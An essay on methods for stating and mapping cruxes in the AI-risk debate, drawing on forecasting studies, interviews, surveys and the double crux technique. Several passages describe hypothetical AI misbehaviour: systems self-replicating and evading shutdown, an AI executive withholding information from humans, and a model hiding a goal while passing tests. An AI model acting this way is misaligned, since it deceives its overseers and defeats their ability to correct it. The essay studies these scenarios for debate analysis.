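# Methods for stating and mapping cruxes in the AI risk debate

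## What a crux is and what the methods are for

People who have studied advanced AI closely disagree widely about how dangerous it is, even when they know the same facts. Two such people might both think that by 2100 AI will very probably outperform humans at nearly all economically useful thinking. They might both know the arguments that such systems could escape human control, and be able to summarize each other's case fairly. Yet one might put the chance of an AI catastrophe that ends human civilization this century at 20%, and the other at about 0.1%.

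In the spring of 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies prediction, brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 skeptics, most of them superforecasters (generalists with a record of unusually accurate short-term forecasts). *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, March 2024) reports the results. After eight weeks of reading and argument, the concerned group's median estimate of the chance of catastrophe was 20%, and the skeptics' was 0.12%. Yet the concerned group's median estimate of the chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 was 88%, and the skeptics' was 90%.

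Researchers and forecasters have developed several methods for finding out what causes a gap like that, from structured conversations to forecasting questions. Most involve searching for cruxes, but a few other terms need defining first.

### Credences and conditional forecasts

A credence is the probability a person gives to a claim. The 20% and the 0.12% are credences that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues call this the "ultimate question", their term for the main question on which the parties differ. They counted as an existential catastrophe human extinction or any collapse that holds world population below one million, or world output below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

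The size of the disagreement depends on the exact wording of the question. When the researchers asked instead about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, the medians were 32% and 1%, still far apart but much closer than before. When they asked about the next thousand years, and counted outcomes such as a halving of the population or very low human well-being, the medians were 40% and 30%. So a good part of the apparent dispute over whether AI is dangerous is about when a disaster would happen and how complete it would be.

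A single credence also leaves out how much the person knows. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) gives the example of a six-sided die of which you have seen only three faces, one with a star and two blank. Going by those faces, the chance of rolling a star is one in three, but the die could have anywhere from one to four stars. Similarly, a person with a 25% credence in catastrophe could have plenty of evidence on both sides or almost none.

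Small probability estimates can also depend heavily on how the question is asked. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, who co-wrote the 2023 study, described a survey of several hundred members of the public. Their median estimate of the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 was 2%. When the researchers gave them a short list of rare events with known probabilities, the median fell to one in 30 million. That change is far bigger than the gap between the concerned and the skeptics. Some people were apparently picking the lowest number on the list, so it's hard to know which answer to believe. Karger's team had not yet tried the same thing on superforecasters or experts.

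A conditional forecast is the probability a person gives to one event on the supposition that another happens. In the 2023 study participants had to suppose that some event had occurred by 2030, and then state their credence in catastrophe by 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with an invented forecaster, Alice, who gives catastrophe a 20% chance. Alice also gives a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown. If that happens, Alice's credence in catastrophe rises to 28%. If it doesn't, the credence falls to 15.7%. These numbers are not free to vary independently. Write U for the ultimate question and C for the other event:

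P(U) = P(C) × P(U if C) + P(not C) × P(U if not C)

For Alice that is 0.35 × 28% + 0.65 × 15.7%, or 20%. A person's current forecast has to equal the average of their forecasts in each case, weighted by how likely they think each case is, so the researchers could ask for Alice's forecast in the "yes" case and work out the "no" case themselves.

Readers can easily misread a conditional forecast as a judgment about cause and effect. Someone might think strict AI rules would help, yet forecast a higher chance of catastrophe if the US government passes them, because legislators would probably have acted in response to something alarming. Rosenberg and colleagues judged that most of their participants answered this way, treating the event as evidence about what the world would be like in 2030.

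### Telling a crux from other claims

A claim is a crux for you if changing your mind about it would also substantially change your mind about the main question. You can test a claim about AI by supposing you are wrong about it and seeing whether your credence on the main question moves. If it barely moves, the claim is not a crux for you, even if you often defend it.

The entry *double crux* on the forum LessWrong gives the example of two people who disagree about whether it is safe to swim in a lake because they disagree about whether there are crocodiles in it. Either would switch sides if persuaded about the crocodiles. The claim that there are crocodiles in the lake is therefore a double crux, which is a claim that is a crux for both parties in opposite directions. A conversation technique for finding such claims is also called double crux.

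Most of what people say in an argument isn't a crux. In *Double Crux*, a chapter from the handbook of the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning, Sabien points out that someone who wants to win has a motive to hide the true crux among eleven supporting points, so that the opponent wastes time on the others. But people also give reasons that aren't cruxes without any ill will. The skeptics in the 2023 study gave several reasons for their low estimates: killing everyone is hard, people will probably solve the problem of controlling AI, and 2100 is too soon. Suppose someone holds all of these and then learns that killing everyone would be easy. Their estimate might rise only from 0.1% to 0.2%, because the other reasons still stand, so the difficulty of killing everyone was a supporting reason but not, on its own, a crux.

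A claim might be a crux only in combination with another. *A taxonomy of Cruxes*, an essay for people who use the technique, calls this a conjunctive crux, meaning that the person would change their mind only if they gave up both claims. For example, someone may be willing to quit a job and start a business only if the work would be more fulfilling and the family would not suffer financially. According to the essay, combinations of two are common, but a combination of ten is a warning that the person has overlooked a simpler underlying claim. A crux can also work in only one direction. You would drop a project if you learned it would bankrupt your company, but learning that it wouldn't isn't enough reason to go ahead.

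Lewis (2017), in *Contra double crux*, argued that double cruxes are rare on topics where reasonable people differ. If that is true of AI risk, the two people at the start of this section may have no double crux, only many considerations that they weigh differently.

A crux is also different from a topic on which people merely disagree, so a list of two sides' disagreements is a poor guide to why they disagree about catastrophe. The participants in 2023 considered whether the US government would by 2030 require AI systems to be tested before release. The concerned group's median was 80% and the skeptics' was 10%, one of the widest gaps on any question. But for the median person in each group, learning the answer would not have changed their estimate of the chance of catastrophe. A question can also matter when the two sides agree on its likely answer. Both groups gave a 5% chance that by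 2030 there would be a convincing theoretical solution to the alignment problem, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend. Such a solution would have cut the concerned group's median credence in catastrophe to 2% and left the skeptics' unchanged.

### Two senses of the word, and red flags

The definition so far ignores how likely the claim is. *A taxonomy of Cruxes* defends this because many claims that turn out to be correct sound ridiculous at first, and a person who checks only the likely ones will miss them. But ignoring likelihood also lets in many useless cruxes. The same essay notes that nearly everyone who favors school uniforms would change their mind if they learned that school uniforms eat people.

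Rosenberg and colleagues used the word in another sense. For them a good crux is a question whose answer a person expects to move them, once they have counted both the size of the move and the chance that it will happen. They gave the name "red flag" to an event that would move a person a great deal if it happened, however unlikely they think it is. (When they sorted the events, they kept "red" for the alarming ones and called the reassuring ones green flags.)

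The clearest example concerns METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Participants considered whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that the best models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade being switched off. A "yes" would have raised the median skeptic's credence in catastrophe tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, but the median skeptic gave it only a 1% chance. For one person with those numbers, the averaging rule puts the credence after a "no" at about 0.09%. This person therefore sees a 99% chance that the answer will barely change their credence. The finding is a red flag and, in the second sense, a weak crux.

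A year-long declared war between major powers would have raised the concerned group's median credence to 40%. They gave such a war an 11.5% chance, which was enough to make the question one of the most informative they saw.

The second sense is bound to make skeptics look stubborn, however open-minded they are. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot consistently expect more than a one-in-ten chance of ending up above 1%, because the average of their possible future estimates would then be higher than 0.1%. It seems best to keep the word "crux" for the first sense, since the second already has a name in the 2023 study, "value of information".

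Both senses of "crux" depend on people's guesses about their own reactions. Karger told 80,000 Hours that it is an open question whether people can forecast how they will update, and reported having seen no good data on it. Sabien also allows that these guesses can be wrong, since two people may settle the claim they had agreed was a crux and one of them may then find that the original belief hasn't changed.

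### The order of the work

Someone first has to collect objections, through interviews or from published writing, because people can't test a claim that no one has thought of. A list of objections doesn't show which ones matter to whom. To find that out, people with opposing views can talk in pairs, each trying the test aloud while the other asks questions. The result is usually clear only to the two people who talked, so another task is to diagram which claims support or attack which. Outsiders can then inspect the diagram and point out what is missing.

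A diagram without numbers doesn't show how much each claim matters. Adding probabilities lets people see how far a change in one belief would change the conclusion. But these probabilities are still opinions, and two people can go on disagreeing about them indefinitely. To resolve such disagreements, people can pose questions that events can answer, each with a date and written rules for deciding the result.

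*A taxonomy of Cruxes* distinguishes a causal crux, which is the reason a person holds a belief, from an evidential crux, which is something they could observe that would change it. In one conversation about whether advertising destroys value, a participant agreed to change position if beer commercials turned out to be harmless. Beer commercials were the case where the belief seemed most secure, not the reason for it. Questions about AI in 2030 are mostly evidential cruxes too. For example, a report from METR might be a sign of a coming catastrophe, but it would not cause one.

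The remaining task is to check later whether anyone changed their view. Real projects do these tasks out of order. In the 2023 study, for example, participants talked, made forecasts and proposed new questions at the same time.

### What counts as success

Methods for stating and mapping cruxes can serve at least three purposes, and a method can be good for one and bad for another.

One aim is to locate the disagreement. By Sabien's standard, two people have succeeded when they accept the same if-then statements, even if they still disagree about the conclusion. Conditional forecasts can measure this. Rosenberg and colleagues imagine two people who put the chance of catastrophe at 1% and 40%. Both think catastrophe is about 90% likely if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030, and very unlikely otherwise. Their whole disagreement is over the chance of such growth, which one puts at 1%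 and the other at 44%. By contrast, the METR question left most of the disagreement between skeptics and concerned participants unexplained. Had the alarming report arrived, the median skeptic would have gone to 1% while the median concerned participant stood at 25%.

Another aim is to help observers, including decision-makers, who may not need the parties to agree. Karger suggested to 80,000 Hours that people who differ by a factor of ten on the risk might still support the same common-sense policies, such as legal liability for AI systems. One skeptic in the 2023 study went further and saw no reason for the policy response to a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying to differ from the response to a 25% chance. Besides the probability, Lohn would have policymakers ask experts how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. Red flags are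 more useful for this purpose than for explaining a dispute, because a government deciding what to monitor wants to know which events would alarm even the skeptics, including events the skeptics consider very unlikely.

Most people probably want these methods to bring the parties closer, but the methods have a weak record of doing so. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports on an earlier tournament in which specialists and superforecasters had four months of discussion and incentives to share their best arguments. Neither side materially moved the other. Scientists who have run joint studies with their opponents report somewhat better results. In the survey *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% said that beliefs had shifted and 24% that they had not, while 41% gave answers classed as "complicated",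 often because both theories had become more refined and neither had won.

Agreement is a doubtful measure of success, since two people can agree on a number that is wrong. Seeking agreement can also conflict with the aim of locating the disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues call a question a "divergent crux" if its answer would be expected to leave two people further apart than they are now. Finding one helps explain why they disagree but gives them no reason to expect that they will ever agree.

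## Collecting the objections that researchers hold

Researchers have collected skeptics' objections through open interviews, through surveys with fixed questions, and by compiling lists from published writing. In an open interview, a skeptic can raise a point the interviewer never thought of, but interviews take so long that the samples are small. A survey can reach thousands of people, but they can mostly respond only to claims its designers thought of. Compiling a list takes little work, but it leaves out everyone who hasn't published, and the compiler can't ask the writers which of their arguments they would give up first.

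### Open interviews

In February and March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each. Gates recruited 92 of them from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, and the other five through recommendations. Gates asked whether and when there would be artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined roughly as AI that could do all current human jobs. Gates then presented two arguments. The first was that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. The second was that such systems will have an incentive to stop people from shutting them off. Gates illustrated the second with an AI chief executive that leaves information out of a memo so that humans will approve its plans.

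Three quarters of the researchers said at some point that AGI would arrive. Of the 95 who responded to the first argument, 55 called it valid and 58 called it invalid at some point in the conversation, so at least 18 did both. Recording only each person's first reaction will misrepresent some of them.

Those who rejected the first argument often said that engineers would solve such problems in their normal work or catch them in testing. Some pointed out that humans have alignment problems too. Those who objected to the second argument mostly said that designers would choose an objective that didn't create the incentive, or that humans or other AI systems would monitor the system. Seventeen said they were more worried about people misusing AI.

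These counts are rough. One person, who hadn't done the interviews, sorted most of the answers into categories, and Gates did not check all of them. Gates also skipped some questions when a researcher seemed uninterested or frustrated. The website AI Risk Discussions now has 83 of the transcripts and a guided tour of the common objections and replies to them. The transcripts are probably more useful than the tour for finding cruxes, because a reader can see how someone arrived at an objection and whether they stuck to it.

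Lukas Trötzmüller, who wrote the tour, also interviewed 22 skeptics in 2022. All belonged to the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, and they either doubted the existential risk from AGI or thought the movement overrated it. One said progress in statistical learning is no evidence that researchers are any closer to finding the missing ingredients of general intelligence. Another doubted that an AI could seize resources, since a lot of real hacking involves persuading someone over the phone. A third thought the people working on AI safety were so good that they would prevent a catastrophe without more help.

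That third objection is a reason not to put more money into AI safety, but it assumes there is a danger to prevent. Trötzmüller had planned to count people who rejected the risk separately from those who thought it got too much attention, but gave up because most of them kept switching between the two questions. Anyone looking for cruxes has to separate these questions, since a crux for how to spend money may not be a crux for whether AI will cause a catastrophe.

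Interviews have also covered people worried about AI risk. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with 17 safety experts, held partly in the hope of catching ideas too vague or intuitive for a survey.

More recently, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) came closer to asking for cruxes directly in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. They invited 182 researchers and, in August and September 2025, interviewed 25 about whether AI will take over AI research and then improve itself faster and faster. When participants made a prediction, the interviewers often asked what evidence would change their minds. In 22 interviews, participants discussed such evidence or the milestones they expected. One suggested an AI that could write 10,000 lines of code, all correct. Another would look for AI that made researchers ten times more productive. These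 answers are candidate evidential cruxes, and few people volunteer them when an interviewer only asks what they believe.

Most of the researchers at leading AI companies saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Some participants attributed this difference to where people work. One said academics who raise the idea of an intelligence explosion risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", and a company researcher said management encourages such discussions. Others said believers tend to leave academia for the companies, or that companies have a motive to exaggerate. If these participants are right, some of the objections and worries that people voice depend on what is respectable among their colleagues. The sample is also far from random, because Field and colleagues found some participants by searching for papers on intelligence explosions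 and others through a training program in AI safety.

### Surveys with fixed questions

Clarke and colleagues surveyed researchers who already worked on AI safety and governance, and the results show how much a fixed list can miss. In August 2020 they contacted 135 people, of whom 75 replied. Respondents had to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and then estimate the chance that each of five scenarios was responsible:

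- a single hostile system quickly becomes capable of taking over the world
- many systems accidentally learn in training to seek influence
- systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about
- AI makes a war between humans far worse
- people misuse AI on purpose

The median for each of these was between 10% and 12.5%. The median for "other scenarios" was 20%, higher than for any listed scenario, and most of the alternatives that respondents described had no public write-up. Respondents also didn't agree on a most likely scenario, and at least one respondent gave each scenario a probability of 70% or more. A skeptic who refutes the scenario in which a single system takes over has therefore answered only some of the people who are worried.

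For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) used a language model to pull objections out of 42 transcripts of Gates's interviews, then rewrote the top nine as statements that people could agree or disagree with. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly researchers with NeurIPS papers, and 111 took the survey. Five of the statements are below, with average agreement on a scale from 1 to 5.

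| Statement | All who agree | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
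| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Although 77% agreed with the statement in the last row (78% in the paper's abstract), 43% also agreed that the risks are overstated, so at least roughly a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both. Someone could consistently think that a 2% chance of catastrophe deserves concern and that people who say 20% are exaggerating. Neither answer is therefore a good guide to how likely a person thinks catastrophe is.

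### Whether unfamiliarity explains low concern

Field also asked how well people knew AI safety terms such as "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different final goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. Only 21% knew this term well or fairly well. (The abstract says that only 21% had heard of it at all. That can't be right, because it would mean 79% had never heard of it, and only 63% said they had either never heard of it or just heard of it.) People who knew the term better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated. Field suggests that some skepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it.

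The evidence for this is weak. The correlation between knowing the term and calling the risks overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers. The safety researchers, most of whom came from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the survey, made up about 9% of the sample. They knew the safety terms better than anyone else and disagreed strongly that the risks are overstated. Including them could create a correlation of about this size even if familiarity and concern were unrelated among everyone else.

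Causation could also run the other way. People who think AGI is centuries away have little reason to read about how it might go wrong, while people who find the idea alarming will read more and learn the vocabulary. The sample may also be skewed. About 90% of the people Field emailed did not reply, and Field acknowledges that those already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to answer.

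People can also accept an idea without knowing its name. In Field's survey, 51% agreed that drives toward self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, which is close to what "instrumental convergence" means. Of the 55 researchers who told Gates that the first argument was valid, 30 had not heard of AI alignment.

Unfamiliarity can't explain all skepticism either. The skeptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study still gave very low estimates after eight weeks of reading and argument. They were mostly forecasters, though, so some of the machine learning researchers in Field's sample might still change their minds if they read more. Field gave respondents a short passage to read, which had no significant effect on their answers, but a few minutes of reading is not the same as knowing a literature. A better test would follow the same people for a year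 or two and check whether they did the reading before or after they became concerned.

### Lists compiled from print

The longest lists of objections come from people who think the objections are wrong. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, sorted about 35 of them into six categories, from objections about priorities ("Too Far") to technical ones ("AI Can't Generate Novel Plans"). The list is a useful checklist, but Yampolskiy also compares some skeptics to people who deny climate change, and ends by proposing ways to reduce skepticism. One of the six categories, "biased objections", includes the objection that most AI researchers are not worried. A reasonable outsider would want to weigh that evidence, even if it might be a bad reason for complacency. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, a longer survey, went further and sorted objections by the "type of mistaken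 thinking involved". A map of the debate built from such a list may include versions of the objections that no skeptic would defend.

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) rebuilt three objections from the popular press as premises and a conclusion. One objection is that people could stop a superintelligent AI at several checkpoints before it could threaten humanity. They could decline to build it, keep control of the resources it needs, avoid automating the whole economy, keep it away from weapons, or switch it off. Swoboda and colleagues reply that a superintelligent system could probably get around every checkpoint except the first, and that the first works only if people recognize the danger in time and cooperate. With the argument laid out this way, a skeptic can say which step they would defend, which is hard to do with a newspaper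 quotation.

Another of the three is that talk of existential risk distracts people from the harm AI does now. Someone could accept this and still think there is a 20% chance that AI causes a catastrophe, so it isn't an objection to the claim that AI might cause one.

Swoboda and colleagues say they did not try to determine whether any particular critic holds a whole argument. Anyone who works from public statements has difficulty knowing which arguments people actually hold. *Why They Disagree* (2025) uses an algorithm to extract the main arguments about AI risk from episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, but warns that the reasoning people express need not be the private reasoning that led to their opinion.

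Some people have listed objections to a view they take seriously themselves. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) sets out the argument for existential risk in three steps and then looks for gaps in it, without claiming that they can't be filled. In 2024 Grace and Nathan Young published AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, with selected counterarguments beside each one. An AI researcher answered with *Ten counter-arguments that AI is (not) an existential risk (for now)*. The researcher still thinks the risk is "absolutely real", but far enough off that work on both capabilities and safety should simply continue. On a list this would count as an objection to AI risk, although the dispute is mostly about timing.

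### From a listed objection to a candidate crux

The first step in Grace's outline is that superhuman AI systems will probably be goal-directed. The second is that their goals will probably be very bad for humans, and the third is that systems with bad goals would be able to take control of the future. One of Grace's objections to the first step is that "goal-directed" can mean several things. A system that always does whatever best serves one fixed goal has a reason to seize every resource it can. But some systems, such as thermostats, push toward an outcome without doing everything they can to reach it. Companies may prefer AI of this second kind, because customers don't want the side effects of the first.

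The objection "AI may not be goal-directed in the dangerous sense" is too vague on its own for anyone to change their mind about. Grace therefore follows each objection with a description of what the world might look like if it is right. If this one is right, AI systems might plan strategy for Walmart but not invent technology to manipulate everybody's brain. Companies that want AI without goals of its own would have no trouble building it, and training would never unexpectedly produce an agent.

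An interviewer can now test the claim by asking a skeptic who relies on this objection to suppose that training regularly produces systems with goals nobody gave them. If the skeptic's credence in catastrophe jumps from, say, 0.1% to 5%, the claim is a crux. If it barely moves, perhaps because the skeptic expects people to switch such systems off, the claim is at most half of a conjunctive crux. The interviewer can then check whether it is a double crux by asking a concerned person to suppose the opposite.

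The belief may never have depended on that version of the argument. *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments* (Jenner and Treutlein, 2022) argues that existing work already answers Grace's objections, or that they disappear if the case for risk is stated slightly differently. Another reader, who thought all three of Grace's steps likely, went through the list looking for reasons to change position and ended up with a crux more general than most of the entries. This reader accepted that mild, thermostat-like agents could exist, but expected superintelligence to come from AI that rapidly improves itself, and thought the process would make it single-minded. The reader thought catastrophe less likely if an economy of milder systems gradually built their successors instead. So the claim to test is whether superintelligence will arrive through rapid self-improvement, which is close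 to a question that Field and colleagues found divided company researchers and academics.

### Framing the questions

A survey can put off people whose objections it is meant to collect. In 2023 AI Impacts, where Grace leads research, invited about 20,000 AI researchers to take a survey, and 2,778 did. Half of them gave at least a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to answer. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes his complaint that many of the questions came "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". For some questions, respondents had to assume that machines will one day outperform humans at every task, which not every AI researcher accepts. Dietterich said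 that almost any answer to those questions could be used to support alarming conclusions.

Grace replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should ask. Some critics also suspected bias because AI Impacts had taken money from funders linked to effective altruism. Grace pointed out that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against expecting AI to drive humanity extinct.

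This is a good defense of asking about extinction, but it doesn't answer the complaint about assumptions. Researchers can reasonably ask people to suppose something they doubt, as long as they also ask how likely people think it is and report the two answers together. Someone who thinks such machines are nearly impossible could say they would be 50% likely to kill everyone if they were built, and still put the overall chance of catastrophe close to zero. Dietterich's complaint is stronger if the aim is to collect objections. A respondent who thinks a question is misconceived can't say so with a percentage, and if they refuse to take part, as Dietterich did, their objection never reaches the data. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, did take part and regretted it, because the questions mentioned extinction without specifying how it would happen.

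Interviewers influence answers too. Gates presented the case for concern and then recorded people's objections, so the transcripts contain reactions to Gates's version of the argument. Of the 58 people with a recorded answer, 24 said they had changed their minds about something during the interview. Trötzmüller's invitation asked for people who thought concerns about AI safety were overblown. One reader pointed out that this could put off people who think the danger is great but current approaches are hopeless. Trötzmüller had interviewed a few such people, and didn't claim the sample was representative.

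### Common objections and important ones

Researchers with many transcripts naturally count how often each objection comes up, which is how Field chose the nine statements. These counts may miss cruxes, because people may often mention an objection that is easy to state, and mention what would actually change their minds once or not at all. In Field's survey, 35% agreed that we can always turn off AI systems that behave badly. Some of them may think AI is safe because of the off switch. Others may think AI will never have goals of its own, so they would hardly care if they learned that the switch didn't work. Field found that these two beliefs tend to go together, along with the belief that the risks are overstated, so a tally may count one underlying view of AI as three separate objections.

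An interviewer could learn more by testing whether each objection is a crux as soon as it comes up. Trötzmüller deliberately didn't count the arguments, and suggested repeating the interviews using the double crux technique. The interviewer would raise many counterarguments to find out which objections mattered.

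## Looking for a double crux in conversation

In a double crux conversation, both people examine their own positions, unlike in the interviews Trötzmüller suggested, where only the skeptic's position would be examined. Instructors at the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) developed the technique for their workshops and published a description of it in 2016.

### The procedure

CFAR lists four preconditions. Each person has to accept that they might be the one who is wrong. Each has to assume that the other came to their beliefs for reasons and isn't just stupid or malicious. Both have to think the question has a true answer, even if nobody could find it in practice. And both have to be curious, if not about the question then at least about how the other person thinks.

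The conversation then has five steps:

1. Find a disagreement. A difference in confidence counts, such as 60% against 90%.
2. Operationalize it, by defining the terms and finding a specific test case. "You should be more outgoing" might become "you should have said hello to Steve in the office yesterday".
3. Look for double cruxes. Each person can list their own cruxes alone, to avoid anchoring on the other's, and then compare lists. They can also do it aloud, saying what it would take to make them give up a belief.
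4. Check the crux by imagining that it has turned out each way. If someone still feels a hesitation, they probably have another reason they haven't mentioned.
5. Repeat, treating the crux as the new disagreement, until the two people reach something they can look up or test.

People often can't say why they believe something. CFAR suggests that they describe the future they expect if they are right, and work back from that to their reasons. It also recommends writing each claim down, so that nobody can quietly change what it means. Sometimes neither person has a single crux, only something like eight reasons of which any five would be enough. In that case, CFAR advises them to say so and continue however seems best.

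### An example about losing control of AI

Suppose Nora thinks AI will probably escape human control and Sam thinks it probably won't. They first have to agree on what escaping control means. Sam pictures an army of robots, while Nora would count a system that copies itself onto rented servers and that nobody manages to switch off. They agree to debate whether, by 2060, some AI system will be pursuing goals its developers object to and no company or government will be able to stop it. Nora gives this a 60% chance and Sam gives it 5%.

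They then write down their reasons separately. Nora thinks that training will give AI systems goals nobody intended, that companies are racing each other, and that a system with bad goals will behave well until it is too powerful to correct. Sam thinks that an AI would struggle to get money and hardware, and that engineers will fix faults as they turn up, as they did with aircraft.

Nora and Sam each test their own list of reasons. If the companies stopped racing, Nora would come down only to 50%, so the race isn't a crux for her. If Sam learned that an AI could easily get money and hardware, he would go from 5% to 6%, because he expects engineers to have fixed it by then. Their double crux is the last reason on both lists, which is whether alignment failures will become visible early enough for people to fix them. Nora would drop to 10% if she learned that they will, and Sam would rise to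 40% if he learned that they won't.

Nora thinks it is 20% likely that failures will show themselves early enough, and Sam thinks it is 90% likely. The averaging rule then fixes their other forecasts:

| | Nora | Sam |
|---|---|---|
| Failures show themselves early enough | 20% | 90% |
| AI escapes control, if they do | 10% | about 1% |
| AI escapes control, if they don't | about 73% | 40% |
| AI escapes control, overall | 60% | 5% |

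If Nora accepted Sam's 90%, her overall estimate would fall to about 16%. If Sam accepted Nora's 20%, his would rise to about 32%. Nora's change would close most of the gap between their overall estimates, while Sam's would close about half of it. Some disagreement would remain because Sam thinks people would have a decent chance of keeping control even if the failures came as a surprise.

The claim is still too vague to check, so they repeat the process. Sam thinks failures will show early because weaker systems already misbehave in ways people notice. Nora thinks a system that can recognize a test will pass it. Both would change their views if they knew whether developers can tell a model with good goals from one that behaves well only because it expects to be tested. Researchers can study that now by having one team train a model to hide a goal and a second team try to find it.

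The next round may be less productive. If the second team finds the hidden goal every time, Nora could fairly reply that the team caught a model less capable than the people examining it, and that she worries about models far more capable than any person. She and Sam now understand each other much better than when they started, but they disagree about whether evidence from weak systems carries over to strong ones. No experiment on weak systems can fully settle that, so they have nothing left to check.

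### When people can't see what their beliefs rest on

Nora and Sam had an easy time because they could say exactly how much each claim would change their views. Real people may be much worse at this. One reader of CFAR's description argued that in politics or religion, the cause of a belief is often a feeling. For example, someone who says uniforms make students feel better about themselves may believe it because they were unhappy at school. The reader thought people should discuss such feelings, since they may be the crux.

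Lewis, who argued that double cruxes are rare, proposed a check on whether people's stated cruxes are real. Suppose you would give up a belief B entirely if you learned that C was false. Then, by your own lights, B can't be true unless C is, so:

P(B) ≤ P(C)

If Nora were 90% sure that AI will escape control but only 70% sure that failures will stay hidden, hidden failures couldn't be a crux for her in this strict sense. If they were, she would have to allow at least a 30% chance that AI stays under control. A person can't be more confident in a conclusion than in a strict crux for it, but Lewis offered to bet, at five to one, that people trained in the technique would break this rule for more than a quarter of their cruxes. Lewis thinks most so-called cruxes are just strong considerations among several. The rule doesn't apply to anyone who uses "crux" more loosely, for a claim that would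 substantially change their mind without reversing it. But a person who breaks it should probably look for the other reasons for their confidence.

AI models are bad at predicting their own cruxes. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) had language models make nine forecasts for each of 59 college basketball games, and extracted the factual questions on which each game's forecasts differed. They also asked the models to predict those questions without seeing the forecasts. When they grouped similar questions, only 13% of the groups contained questions from both lists. Randomly shuffling the questions between the lists raised this to 39%, so the models had mostly predicted the wrong disagreements. For one game, a model predicted a dispute about free-throw performance, but its forecasts differed over how many turnovers a team had forced in an earlier match.

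This is only weak evidence about people. The models in the main runs were small, and Reber and colleagues counted every crux equally, so some of the missed questions may not have mattered much. But researchers could run a similar test on human forecasters by first asking for their cruxes and then comparing these with the reasons they later write down.

### When people disagree about what counts as evidence

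Another early objection was that double crux works only between people who share a theory of knowledge. If one person relies on reasoning from principles and the other on observation, or one on faith and the other on doubt, each attempt to find a double crux may just end at that same difference. They could try to find a double crux about theories of knowledge, but they may not agree on how to settle that either.

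CFAR partly concedes this, since its description makes belief in an objective answer a precondition. When a different reader complained that "students should wear uniforms" has no objective answer, CFAR replied that people say such things as a rough summary of something more definite, and that their partner can offer three or four possible meanings and ask which is right. That is a good answer about vague wording, but it doesn't help two people who agree on the wording and disagree about what would count as evidence. Another reader gave the best reply to the original objection, pointing out that people usually have beliefs before they have a theory of knowledge, so it may help to ask how they came to hold those beliefs.

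A double crux may be useless if it is too fundamental to resolve in one conversation. Lewis described how good philosophers handle a dispute about euthanasia when one judges acts by their consequences and the other by moral rules. They recognize that this difference is a double crux, but they also know that neither will give up a whole moral theory in an afternoon, so they discuss something on which one of them might change their mind.

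Two people can also share standards of evidence but have no evidence to apply them to. A reader of Sabien's chapter compared one conversation to people who know no medicine arguing about whether a surgeon is cutting correctly. They searched their own beliefs for something testable when they should have consulted a textbook. Newcomers to AI risk could easily make the same mistake.

### When one side isn't being honest

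Sabien defends assuming good faith by comparing it to guessing the colors of marbles drawn from a bag in which 70% are black. The best strategy is to guess black every time, which is right 70% of the time. Guessing white at random 30% of the time lowers accuracy to 58%. Similarly, if most people are honest, you will misjudge the fewest people by assuming everyone is honest, unless you have specific evidence against someone.

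This argument assumes that every mistake is equally bad. In a public dispute, a person who lists the weak points of their own case may give an opponent material to use against them, which is much worse than wasting an hour being polite to someone dishonest. The technique is also harder to use when only one person knows about it. CFAR warns that if someone already sees you as an enemy, a suggestion to discuss the underlying reasons for their beliefs will sound like a trap. It advises asking "What do you see that I don't?" and being the first to say what would change your own mind.

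### Whether the crux is what helps

One reader suggested that looking for a crux might help very little. Perhaps people have better conversations simply because they stop trying to win, and any task that got them to cooperate would work as well. Lewis similarly argued that if the technique requires humility, curiosity and a willingness to change one's mind, people who have all three would probably do fine without it.

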